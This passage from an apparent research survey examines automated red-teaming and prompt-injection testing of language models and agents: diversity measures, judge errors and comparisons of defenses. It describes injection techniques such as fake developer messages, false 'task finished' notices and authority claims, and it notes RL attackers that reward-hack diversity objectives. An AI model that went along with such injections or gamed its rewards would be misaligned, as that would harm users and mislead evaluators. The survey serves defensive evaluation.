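*MIRROR* (Singh, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) requires each new attack to be novel. Its search takes ideas from a store of successful attacks, and a filter rejects any new attack that matches a known one or one accepted earlier in the same run. Two attacks match if they contain the same letters and digits in the same order, regardless of case, spacing or punctuation. This check takes little compute and always gives the same result, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase passes it.

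They tested MIRROR on an assistant that looks up documents before answering, with malicious text planted among the documents. Three methods that start from known attacks succeeded in 58% to 77% of test cases, but 73% to 84% of their attacks were exact copies of known ones. Without the copies, their success rates fell to between 6% and 9%. MIRROR reached 47% with no copies. Two methods that do not draw on known attacks reached 63% and 79%, also with no copies, so on this task the filter prevented repetition but did not give MIRROR the highest success rate. When the attacker could only send requests directly, MIRROR had the highest success rate, 31%.

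Mitra's *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over short descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description specifies a strategy, a way of encoding the text and a persona, and a template turns it into a prompt. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges. The description and the prompt's length determine the cell, so attacks count as different based on categories the author chose, and no model has to label them. The search filled 36 cells. None of the prompts worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so exploit coverage for that model was zero even though some cells were occupied.

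Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *EvoFlint*, consider a fixed list of styles less suited to conversations. Their attacks are plans for multi-turn conversations. They keep the risk categories but replace the style axis with a measure of how similar two plans' descriptions are. What counts as different therefore depends on the text-embedding model that turns the descriptions into lists of numbers. Within each category, the search keeps plans for differing from their nearest neighbors and for outperforming them. The archived plans elicited 35.8% of 159 harmful behaviors from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59.7% from GPT-5.4.

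Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, group similar prompts into species instead of using a grid. Their search uses the species when choosing which prompts to alter next. They tried two measures of similarity, one that compares embeddings and one that asks a model whether two prompts imply each other. They also tried two grouping rules, one that gathers prompts around a leader and one that links prompts through chains of close neighbors.

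Applied to the same 3,139 prompts, the four combinations produced 463, 356, 167 and 10 species. The implication measure with chains produced the fewest and put 96% of the prompts it grouped in a single species. Of the prompts it grouped, 80.6% were off the topic of their species, compared with 1.7% for embeddings with chains. In a chain, each prompt can be similar to the next even when the prompts at the two ends have nothing in common.

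More species did not mean higher scores either. In ten runs of 2,000 prompts each, the combination that typically ended with two species reached the same median score for its 50 best prompts as one that ended with 55. The differences between grouping rules were too uncertain to rank them. But the highest-scoring prompts from the search with more species covered about 20 topics, while those from the other search included many variants of a few. Shelar and Desell conclude that a species count does not show that a search has achieved both quality and diversity.

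*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) takes its attack types from real chats, whereas the methods described so far take theirs from a researcher's list or a measure of similarity. Its researchers collected about 16,850 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, keeping those that drew harmful replies from a lightly protected model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in some of the prompts, then had GPT-4 find these and new ones in the rest. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics, which they grouped into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions. To generate an attack, a language model rewrites a harmful request using several sampled tactics, and two filters remove results that are off topic or no longer harmful.

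GPT-4 therefore determines what counts as a tactic, and an embedding model with a fixed threshold determines whether two tactics are the same. With GPT-4 as the target, the method's success rate at finding one to five distinct attacks on the same request averaged 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR, which revises its attacks after seeing the target's replies. The two methods had almost equal success rates at finding a single attack.

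Only the individual tactics come from users, not the combinations. In the main comparison, every attack included one particular tactic, and the others were chosen at random. The generated attacks may not match how often people used each tactic in the original chats or which tactics they used together.

### What an archive leaves out and what it adds

An archive built on a grid does not record how often each type of attack works. If the search tries two types 1,000 times each, and one works 900 times and the other once, each fills one cell. The number of attempts in the search log would not supply this information, because Rainbow Teaming is designed to focus on the cells where it has had the least success.

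Grids may also include attack types that no one uses. Crossing ten risks with ten styles produces 100 combinations, and the search tries to fill all of them, even if no attacker has ever combined, say, election misinformation with a rare dialect. An equal-weight average counts each combination as much as the most common real attack.

Yet the grid can miss types that attackers do use. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation of their method, and Shihab and Afrin point out that two attacks in one cell can differ substantially. Shihab and Afrin also prove that the share of cells a developer has repaired does not by itself limit how severe the worst remaining cell can be. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, they repaired the 96% that the search had reached, but the worst remaining cell was still 62% as severe as the worst at the start. To guarantee a limit, a developer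 would need to bound how far any possible attack lies from a tested one and how quickly severity can change over that distance, and a count of repaired cells provides neither bound.

### When the judge is wrong

These searches depend on an automatic judge, and each additional attempt at a cell is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, its errors are independent, and one success is enough to fill a cell. The chance that 100 failed attempts falsely fill the cell is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A target with no weaknesses would therefore appear to have an exploit coverage of about 63%, or 95% with 300 attempts per cell. To keep this figure below 5% with 100 attempts, the judge's false-success rate would have to be at most about 0.05%. Coverage figures from searches of different lengths are therefore hard to compare,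 even if they use the same judge.

Missing a real success matters less, since the search can find another. Mitra uses a judge that looks for refusal phrases, and estimates from a sample of 50 responses that it is wrong about 12% of the time, mostly because it misses partial successes. The sample contained no false successes. But even if all 50 responses had been failures, the false-success rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is far too high when the search makes 100 attempts per cell.

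A false success also stays in the archive until the judge ranks another prompt above it. In the meantime, the search may use it as a parent, and its descendants may inherit whatever caused the judge's error. Samvelyan and colleagues saw something similar when they used Llama Guard's score to select prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) measured by Llama Guard went up, but the ASR measured by GPT-4 was lower than with their usual method. This is one reason they use pairwise comparisons. They measure the final ASR with models not used for selection.

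Researchers who apply MAP-Elites to robots call this the problem of "lucky" solutions. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) describes quality-diversity algorithms as very sensitive to noise in both the score and the features that determine the cell. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that some stored solutions performed worse when run again than the archive had recorded. Noise in the features also affects searches for attacks. If a generator writes 1,000 versions of one style and a labeler gets 5% wrong, about 50 could fill cells for styles that the generator never used.

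The most common remedy, according to *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), is to evaluate each solution several times before storing it. In the example above, requiring two independent judgments would reduce the chance of a falsely filled cell from 63% to about 1%. But a judge that misreads a reply once will probably misread it again, so the second judgment should come from a different model or a person. Singh and colleagues require each attack to succeed again when they replay it against the real target. This helps filter out attacks that succeeded by chance, but not those that the judge wrongly scores as successes both times. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses the same small model as the judge to select attacks and to calculate the share of the archive that succeeds. This keeps the scoring consistent, but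 any false success that the judge let into the archive is likely to be counted as a success in the result too.

Human checks suggest that the automatic judge's errors are not negligible. In a version of Rainbow Teaming for cybersecurity, the judge counted all 100 prompts in each archive as successful, while human experts accepted between 80 and 94, depending on the target. In the main setting, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 81% of replies, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (83%), so some of the disagreement reflects uncertainty about what counts as unsafe, which a better judge would not remove.

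If a developer then tests a detector on the archive, some of the supposed attacks will not work. Letting one of these through counts as a miss, even though the model behind the detector would have resisted it.

### What the papers claim about deployment

Samvelyan and colleagues do not present their archives as a sample of real attacks, but they cite real use to justify one choice. They sometimes allow four replies per prompt because users can repeat a prompt in the hope of a different answer. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that Rainbow Teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. This is evidence that a developer found the method useful, but it does not show whether an archive's ASR predicts anything about deployment.

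Wang and colleagues argue that defining diversity by risk and style fits "real-world security threats" better than counting words does, but they do not support this with a comparison to observed attacks. They also argue that their attacks can help developers strengthen safeguards before release, which is plausible for any method that finds many working attacks. Qiao and colleagues note that their search could also optimize for stealth or other traits relevant to a deployment, but they did not use such traits in their experiments.

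None of the experiments with Rainbow Teaming, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming or MIRROR tests whether a defense's score on generated attacks matches how well it later performs against attacks from users. The experiments also measure attack success against a model or an assistant rather than a detector's recall on the same attacks.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* comes closest to testing on attacks from outside the generator, but it tests whether generated attacks are useful for training a model, not for predicting how well a defense will work. Its researchers trained a model on 200,000 examples from their dataset, which also includes harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The ASR of a separate set of human-written jailbreak templates fell from 66.0% to 14.0%, compared with 27.3% for a model trained on older, publicly available safety data.

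## Experiments on whether diversity measures capture different attacks

Novelty rewards, filters and archives all need a rule for deciding when two attacks differ. Suppose one injection in the pancake example is written as a message from the assistant's developer, and another as a notice that the summary is finished and the recipe is the next task. They use different techniques, so a defense that stops one may fail against the other. Putting the developer injection in capital letters and adding a sentence about the weather changes the text but keeps the same technique. Generators often satisfy diversity rules with changes like these, and a few experiments examine what happens to models trained on the resulting attacks.

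### What the common measures compare

Token overlap is the share of words or word sequences that two texts have in common. Like the filters in Rainbow Teaming and MIRROR, it misses paraphrases. It can also make two long injections look almost identical even if the one sentence that differs contains a different trick.

Embedding distance compares the embeddings of two texts, usually with the formula

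distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

where x and y are the two embeddings. Texts with similar meanings should have a distance near zero even if they share few words. But the meaning of an attack includes its topic and goal as well as its technique. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, point out that two injections can be close together and redirect an agent in different ways, or far apart and use the same strategy.

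Testers often report the average distance between attacks, which is a poor guide to the number of techniques. Suppose a collection consists of k groups of near-identical attacks, any two groups are a distance D apart, and group i contains a share pᵢ of the attacks. For two attacks drawn at random,

average distance = D × (1 − p₁² − p₂² − … − pₖ²).

Two equal groups give 0.5D, ten give 0.9D and a hundred give 0.99D, so the average barely differs between ten techniques and a hundred. A collection with 70% of its attacks in one group and 1% in each of 30 others gives 0.51D, about the same as two equal groups.

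Style labels sort attacks into categories such as role play or misspelling, so a reworded attack should keep its label. Like an archive's grid, the labels can omit styles that attackers use and group quite different attacks together.

Technique labels sort attacks by how their text is constructed. *AutoPI* has a language model label each successful injection using a list of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Capital letters and irrelevant openings don't count as diversity under this system, but a different list would give different results. An injection that combines several techniques gets several labels, so in a small sample the measure favors generators that combine techniques. Such combinations are common, with a median of three techniques per injection template in the collections that the list's creators studied.

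Technique labels may also be too coarse for testing a detector, since a detector can flag one wording of a technique and miss another. He and colleagues describe a search that rewrote an injection as a statement containing no commands, which got past filters that had learned to recognize commands. A thousand rewordings of one technique can therefore help test whether a detector depends on wording, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle other techniques.

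### Rewards for style, and how generators satisfy them

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had one language model write a long list of attack goals, each with its own question for judging success, and trained another model to write attacks for those goals. The attacks did well on the usual distance-based measures of diversity, but when the researchers read them, they found that the attacker often relied on a small set of tactics. The variety of goals may explain the good scores, because an injection that makes an assistant recommend exercise and one that makes it write like a pirate differ in topic even if both use the same trick.

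They therefore let the attacker make several attempts in a row, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded attacks that succeeded and differed from those attempts in style or tactics. They report that the attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and remained effective. According to *AutoPI*, however, their measure of style was still based on embeddings.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains a model by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Its attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, but the paper describes how attackers "reward-hack" diversity objectives, earning the reward without producing the diversity it was meant to encourage. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the generator satisfied its diversity check by changing capital letters or adding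 irrelevant text. *AutoPI* notes that such edits can inflate embedding distances as well as token measures.

A calculation shows why this is hard to prevent. Suppose the reward is the success rate plus a weight λ times a novelty score. A known attack works 90% of the time, and surface edits give it a novelty score of 0.3. A new technique works 20% of the time at first and has a novelty score of 0.5. The new technique gets a higher reward only if λ is above 3.5. But at that weight, an attack that never works and has a novelty score of 0.5 gets 1.75, almost as much as the edited attack's 1.95. A larger weight would therefore encourage useless novelty along with new techniques.

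### Measuring how far a generator has narrowed

Tava avoided the problem of varied goals by comparing only attacks on the same harmful request. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks per request. If d(u) is the average embedding distance between the attacks on one request after u updates, and d(0) is the same figure for the untrained attacker, then

attack diversity retention = sum of d(u) over requests / sum of d(0) over requests.

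A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread. Tava counted diversity as reduced only if the value and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacks were still effective. All three runs met this standard at the end, but not at two earlier checks.

Longer attacks tended to be closer together even before training, which complicates the measurement because the average attack grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the narrowing was smaller.

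| After the last update | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Diversity retention, similar lengths | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Share of successful training attacks that use hypothetical framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The last row shows how often the attacker presented the request as fiction or a thought experiment. Runs 1 and 3 have almost the same diversity retention, but one strategy accounts for 79% of successes in Run 1, while Run 3 is fairly evenly split between this strategy and three others. The distance score does not reflect this difference. The labels are only a rough check, though, because they come from the same embedding model, each attack has only one label, and no person reviewed them.

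Counting near-duplicates would also have missed much of the change. Hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, but by the end of training only 13% to 21% of the attacks on the same request were near-duplicates by Tava's definition, an embedding similarity above 0.95. A filter that removed near-duplicates would have kept most of the attacks and could have left one strategy dominant.

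### A larger collection that trained a weaker model

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested how well two collections of generated attacks prepare a model for other attacks. They compared RL-Hammer with the generator from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which also uses reinforcement learning and can only query the system it attacks. Zorz reports that both generators attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

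| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, of 560 | 385 | 187 |
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Working attacks per broken task | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, of 40 | 19 | 11 |

The last row gives the result for whichever of the three attacks did best against each copy. PISmith broke twice as many tasks and found 67% more attacks, yet the copy trained on those attacks was easier to hijack. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

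They attribute the gap at least partly to the kind of repetition that Hong and colleagues described. A generator may, for example, keep writing attacks that tell the agent the user's task is already finished. Both generators have diversity checks, but these measure differences in wording. By the researchers' own measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training.

The evidence for a real difference is fairly weak. If the two results came from separate random samples of 40 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Both copies faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more informative. Even if neither collection were better, at least three of four independent setups would favor RL-Hammer's collection 31% of the time. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against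 the unprotected model, so the results don't measure how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

The attack counts may also depend on luck. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran a different search against GPT-4o-mini 28 times and found that the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, could change the outcome by a factor of eight. If each generator ran only once, a ratio of 1.7 between their counts could easily be due to chance.

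The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of variety, because the two collections differ in size and in the tasks they cover. A cleaner test would keep the number of training attacks fixed and change only the number of techniques. *AutoPI* cites a jailbreak study, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which found that training sets of the same size gave better resistance to unseen attacks when they covered more attack skills.

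### Two templates and an unseen attack

*AutoPI* also cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which training on attacks clustered around two templates raised the attack success rate (ASR) of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%. Out of 420 attacked tasks, that is a rise from about 108 successful attacks to 129. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on static attacks together with attacks that RL-Hammer had generated against the model. The generated attacks concentrated on the two templates, which also occur in the AgentDojo benchmark.

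However, in the same experiment, the average ASR across five attack families that the researchers had set aside for testing fell from 33.3% to 19.6% of tasks. A search that adapted its attacks to the trained model succeeded on 40.0% of 40 vulnerable tasks, compared with 57.5% before training.

The fall in the average may be misleading because the two templates that RL-Hammer converged on are among the five families in the test. The researchers had kept them out of the static training attacks, but the generator produced them anyway. Much of the improvement could therefore come from attacks that had become familiar during training, as one would expect if the model had learned two patterns. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed with no attack present, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

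He and colleagues compared the model before and after training on the whole set, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the generated attacks from that of the static ones. It shows that a model can become more vulnerable to one family of attacks while its average improves, but not that the generated attacks made the model less robust overall.

### Rewarding techniques instead of wording

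He and colleagues then gave the generator a reward for using strategies that earlier attacks do not explain. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description of how each attack presents its request, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector.
2. From the descriptions of earlier successful attacks, a program learns a small set of recurring components, called primitives. It minimizes ½‖X − VA‖² + α‖A‖₁, where X contains the descriptions, V the primitives and A their weights. The last term keeps most weights at zero, so that a few primitives account for each description.
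3. For each new attack, the program selects the primitives that best reconstruct its description, and a language model judges on a scale from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack.
4. The generator receives a diversity reward of 1 − (score − 1)/4, in addition to its reward for success.
5. Every 50 training steps, the program adds successful attacks with a score of 1 or 2 to its records and learns the primitives again.

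A strategy therefore earns a high reward when it is new and a lower one once the primitives include it. Putting an attack in capital letters should not raise the reward, provided that the model writing the descriptions ignores capitalization. But a generator might still earn a high reward with familiar attacks if this model describes them in unusual terms.

One experiment tested the diversity reward by dividing training into phases of 50 steps, training a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and testing each defender on an attack family called ChatInject. It also measured how well a fixed set of primitives, learned beforehand, explained the attacks. Without the reward, this score rose from 0.80 in the first phase to 0.86 in the last, and ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% to 25% of attacked tasks. With the reward, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.66 and the success rate fell from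 50% to 20%.

The reward did push the generator away from familiar strategies, at least by this measure, but its benefit to the defender is less certain. The fall from 50% was large mainly because the run with the reward started so badly. The two runs ended only five percentage points apart, and the run without the reward had already reached 20% in its first phase.

PIPETTE, a system from the researchers who compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, takes a similar approach. According to Zorz, it sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the generator an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it has not found before. On AgentDojo, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that revised their injections over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of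 ordinary tasks after training, up from 61.86%.

PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request, and this may account for much of its success. He and colleagues tested a comparable check separately. Adding it to the training that had produced the average ASR of 19.6% lowered the average to 4.2%. PIPETTE's low ASRs are therefore not evidence that variety alone makes a model robust.

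### Changing the target

A generator's attacks can also become less varied when the target never changes, because the same attack keeps working. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI addressed this by training an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacks. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and completing their original tasks. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies.

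OpenAI's solution was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that were highly resistant to different types of attack. No single strategy then works against all of them, so the attacker has to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they take as evidence of diverse strategies.

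This test compares the effects of attacks instead of their texts, so an edit that makes no difference to any model doesn't count as diversity. But attacks that share a technique might also fail to transfer if the attacker adjusts the details to each model. Wallace and colleagues judge the variety of the finished GPT-Red's attacks by reading examples, and they do not report a count of techniques.

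OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written injections from a 2025 competition against the new model, none succeeded. This is better evidence than a test on more attacks from GPT-Red, because the injections came from another source. But the injections were static and written before GPT-5.6 existed, and OpenAI did not compare the model with one trained on less varied attacks.

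*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods that reward diversity mostly add variety within a few kinds of attack that are easy to find. In one example, three differently worded prompts all ask how to find out where somebody lives. The paper's method periodically trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarts the attacker from its original state. The easy attacks no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find others.

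They trained one copy of the target on each collection and attacked it with the other generator. Attacks from the new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on attacks from GFlowNets, the method for sampling varied attacks that Wang and colleagues also tested. GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on the new method's attacks. The new collection evidently covered nearly everything in the GFlowNet collection, which lacked many of the new attacks.

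Yun and colleagues also measured how often trained models resisted test attacks from a range of generators. Models trained on attacks from a generator rewarded only for success resisted 81.5% of the test attacks, averaged over four target models. When the generator also had a novelty reward of the kind Hong and colleagues proposed, the rate was 82.9%, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. Models trained on attacks from GFlowNets resisted 91.0%, and those trained on attacks from the new method resisted 99.7%. A novelty reward may therefore do little for a defense, even if it raises diversity scores. The new method's lead is harder to interpret because the test attacks came from the methods being compared, and people may attack in other ways.

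### What attack counts and distance scores show about a defense

Attacks that use the same technique tend to succeed or fail together, so a detector's recall on thousands of them is less precise than the number suggests. Survey statisticians use a correction for samples that consist of similar groups:

effective number of attacks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of attacks, m is the number per technique, and ρ is the correlation between results for attacks that use the same technique. Suppose that PISmith's 7,132 attacks were divided equally among ten techniques, a number invented for this example. With a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much information as 20 independent attacks, and with a correlation of 0.1, about as much as 99. If every attack using a given technique had the same result, the effective number would be ten.

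Counts of successful attacks also include the judge's errors. In one configuration, *Large Empirical Case Study* recorded 18 apparent successes, none of which proved to be a real attack. Even if all the successes are real, thousands of them may exploit the same weakness.

Distance scores are most useful for detecting repetition. If the average distance between attacks on the same request drops sharply during training, and attack length does not explain the drop, the generator is probably repeating itself. But a high or stable score does not show that the attacks use many techniques, because surface edits and varied goals can both raise it.

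To show that a detector handles varied attacks, a developer therefore needs to report the recall for each technique and how many attacks each recall figure is based on. The developer also needs to report results on a family of attacks that was left out of training and that the generator has not rediscovered.

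## Comparing defenses by success rate and by coverage

Suppose ten different attacks each work half the time against an unprotected assistant, and a tester tries each equally often. One defense halves the success rate of all ten. A second defense stops three of them completely and has no effect on the other seven. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of attempts that succeed, falls from 50% to 25% with the first defense and to 35% with the second. But all ten attacks still sometimes work against the first defense, compared with only seven against the second. Which defense the tester prefers will therefore depend on whether they count how often the assistant fails or in how many ways.

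The better choice depends on what the attacks do. If all ten lead to the same harm, neither defense helps much against a persistent attacker. Someone who tries each attack once has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once against the first defense and a 99% chance against the second. But if the three blocked attacks are the only ones that can move the user's money, the second defense keeps the money safe, while the first only forces the attacker to try a few more times.

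### How ASPIRE counts vulnerabilities

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) report both success rates and coverage for three real defenses in *ASPIRE*. ASPIRE is an automated system, built mostly at Google, that looks for ways to hijack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. It describes every test by the consequence the attacker wants (such as an unauthorized invitation to a company's chat workspace), the method (such as disguising the request as a routine record), and the environment that holds the injected text (such as the name of a chat channel). Each distinct combination counts as a unique vulnerability once one test of it succeeds.

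The search begins by analyzing the agent's tools to produce an initial list of consequences and methods. In each of the eight rounds that follow, two prompted language models propose up to eight tests each. The "explore" model looks for consequences that no test has achieved yet. The "exploit" model checks whether other methods or environments also produce consequences that a test has already achieved. Another model writes the injected text and a harmless user request that will lead the agent to read it. A test succeeds only if programmed checks find that the harmful action took place and the record of the run links it to the injection.

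He, Mitra and colleagues also ran the search with only one of the two models. ASR here is the share of executed tests that succeed.

| Search | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search had a higher ASR than the explore-only search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities, because it could work only with the candidates from the initial analysis. The two columns cover slightly different tests. The 52.4% is an average for the AgentDojo benchmark alone, but the 96 vulnerabilities evidently include those from a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because they involve more tools than AgentDojo has.

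### Three defenses, several rankings

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked and treats an action that still occurs as a sign of injection. PIGuard is a trained detector. He, Mitra and colleagues ran a new search against each defense, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the agent's model.

| | No defense | Spotlighting | MELON | PIGuard |
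|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, AgentDojo tests | 52.4% | 45.9% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| ASR, AgentDyn tests | 37.8% | 36.3% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| Unique vulnerabilities | 96 | 89 | 78 | 84 |
| Consequences achieved | 43 | 40 | 37 | 38 |
| Methods that worked | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading tools exploited | 60 | 61 | 57 | 55 |
| Action tools exploited | 52 | 58 | 52 | 50 |

PIGuard has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on both benchmarks. MELON barely lowers the ASR on AgentDojo, yet it removes 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard and 7.3% for Spotlighting. Attacks exploited the fewest tools when the agent used PIGuard, and slightly more tools with Spotlighting than with no defense.

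None of the defenses reduces the number of working methods, but this count is a coarse measure. ASPIRE has only six categories of method, and one success anywhere keeps a category in the count. The 96 vulnerabilities average 16 per method, so a defense could remove most of them without eliminating any method. The result also doesn't mean that all six methods work for every consequence.

The differences are also small, and the results give only one figure per setting, with no range from repeated runs. In AgentDojo's office-work suite, the ASR rose from 35.4% to 47.7% when the agent had Spotlighting. He, Mitra and colleagues suggest that the markers may make the injected text easier for the model to parse, or that clear refusals may help the search find better tests sooner. The rise could also be due to chance. A run has at most 128 tests, so the standard error of the difference would be about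 six percentage points even if the tests were independent, which they are not, because some build on earlier ones. The gap of six vulnerabilities between MELON and PIGuard is therefore weak evidence that MELON eliminates more of them.

Finding fewer vulnerabilities may not mean that the defense has eliminated any. Suppose a defense cuts the chance that a single test exposes a given vulnerability from 40% to 20%. With four tests per vulnerability, the search would find 87% of them without the defense and 59% with it. With 20 tests per vulnerability, it would find almost all of them in both cases. The count from a short search therefore can't be used to tell whether a defense blocks some attacks or makes every attack less reliable.

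### What should count as one vulnerability

The count of 96 depends on which differences make two attacks distinct. If the environment did not matter, an unauthorized payment caused by the same method in an email and in a calendar entry would count once instead of twice. If the agent's route through its tools mattered too, the count would probably be higher. Part of the list also comes from the search, because the explore model is allowed to add new consequences. Its instructions forbid synonyms of existing ones, but a language model decides what counts as a synonym.

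The units seem to vary even within *ASPIRE*. One table lists 27 environments in the two benchmarks, while the table on defenses counts 40. The claim of near-complete coverage is based on the search reaching all 27 environments and exploiting 98.4% of the tools that agents use to read content. The search exploited 58% (52 of 90) of the tools that change something in the world and so do most of the harm.

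The consequence is arguably the part of the definition that matters most to the person using the agent. Someone who wants to steal money won't accept a false calendar entry instead, so blocking every route to a payment protects the user from that attacker. If a defense blocks one method but leaves five others that lead to the same payment, the attacker will just switch methods. Attackers can still achieve 37 consequences against MELON and 38 against PIGuard, so the two defenses are practically tied on this measure.

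### A fixed list of techniques

Defenses are easier to compare when every tester uses the same list of attack types. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) introduced PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how their text is constructed, regardless of the attacker's goal or the delivery channel. It has six classes, each defined by the part of the text that the attacker changes. Damianakis and Psounis then built AutoPI, which uses PIAtlas to generate attacks and count them.

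| What the attacker changes | Examples | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Overriding earlier instructions | 7 | 26 |
| Its apparent source (structural spoofing) | Imitating structured data | 5 | 14 |
| Its legibility (obfuscation) | Encoding, switching languages | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply (social engineering) | Claims of authority, urgency | 7 | 32 |
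| The situation (scenario framing) | Personas, fiction | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response (output coercion) | Suppressing refusals | 3 | 18 |

Damianakis and Psounis derived the classes from an account of what a model decides before it acts on an instruction, such as who wrote it and whether there is a good reason to obey. They call the classes a heuristic and expect to revise the list as new attacks appear.

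*AutoPI* defines technique coverage as the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques for which at least one injection succeeded. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful injection from its text alone, and a label normally counts if at least two of them agree. The calls do not include the attacker's identity or the requested technique. This matters because the generator does not always use the technique requested. Among the labeled scenarios that AutoPI broke in its first pass through the list, only 73% of the injections showed the requested sub-technique.

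### AutoPI and its rivals

AutoPI attacks each scenario separately. A scenario pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. AutoPI can begin with a fixed template. In the explore phase, a language model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. In the exploit phase, the model rewrites failed injections without changing their sub-technique. A judge model guides the rewrites by reading the record of each attempt and explaining why it failed. The search normally stops at the first success.

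The main experiment covers nearly all of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant models, and AutoDojo has a language model improve injections step by step. In the table, ASR is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke at least once while using no more compute than the full version of AutoPI. The coverage figures for the other three attackers come from longer runs.

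| Attacker | ASR | Techniques, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| AutoPI, explore only | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 |
| AutoPI, explore and exploit | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

AutoDojo is not in the table because it skips the hardest of the four suites. On the other three, it broke at most 62.2% of scenarios, and its successful attacks covered 21 techniques.

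The two versions of AutoPI that exploit failed attempts show the trade-off between success rate and coverage most clearly, because they use the same models and differ only in how they search. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting the template broke 67.0% of scenarios and covered 20 techniques, while searching the whole taxonomy broke 42.9% and covered 31. Starting from a template that nearly works is efficient, but it keeps the search close to that template.

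Climbing the Hill has the highest attack success rate in the table, but more than 99% of its successful injections claim some kind of authority. If these injections were used to test a defense, a detector that recognized only claims of authority could flag almost all of them. Its high recall would not measure how well it handles a request hidden in a story or written in another language.

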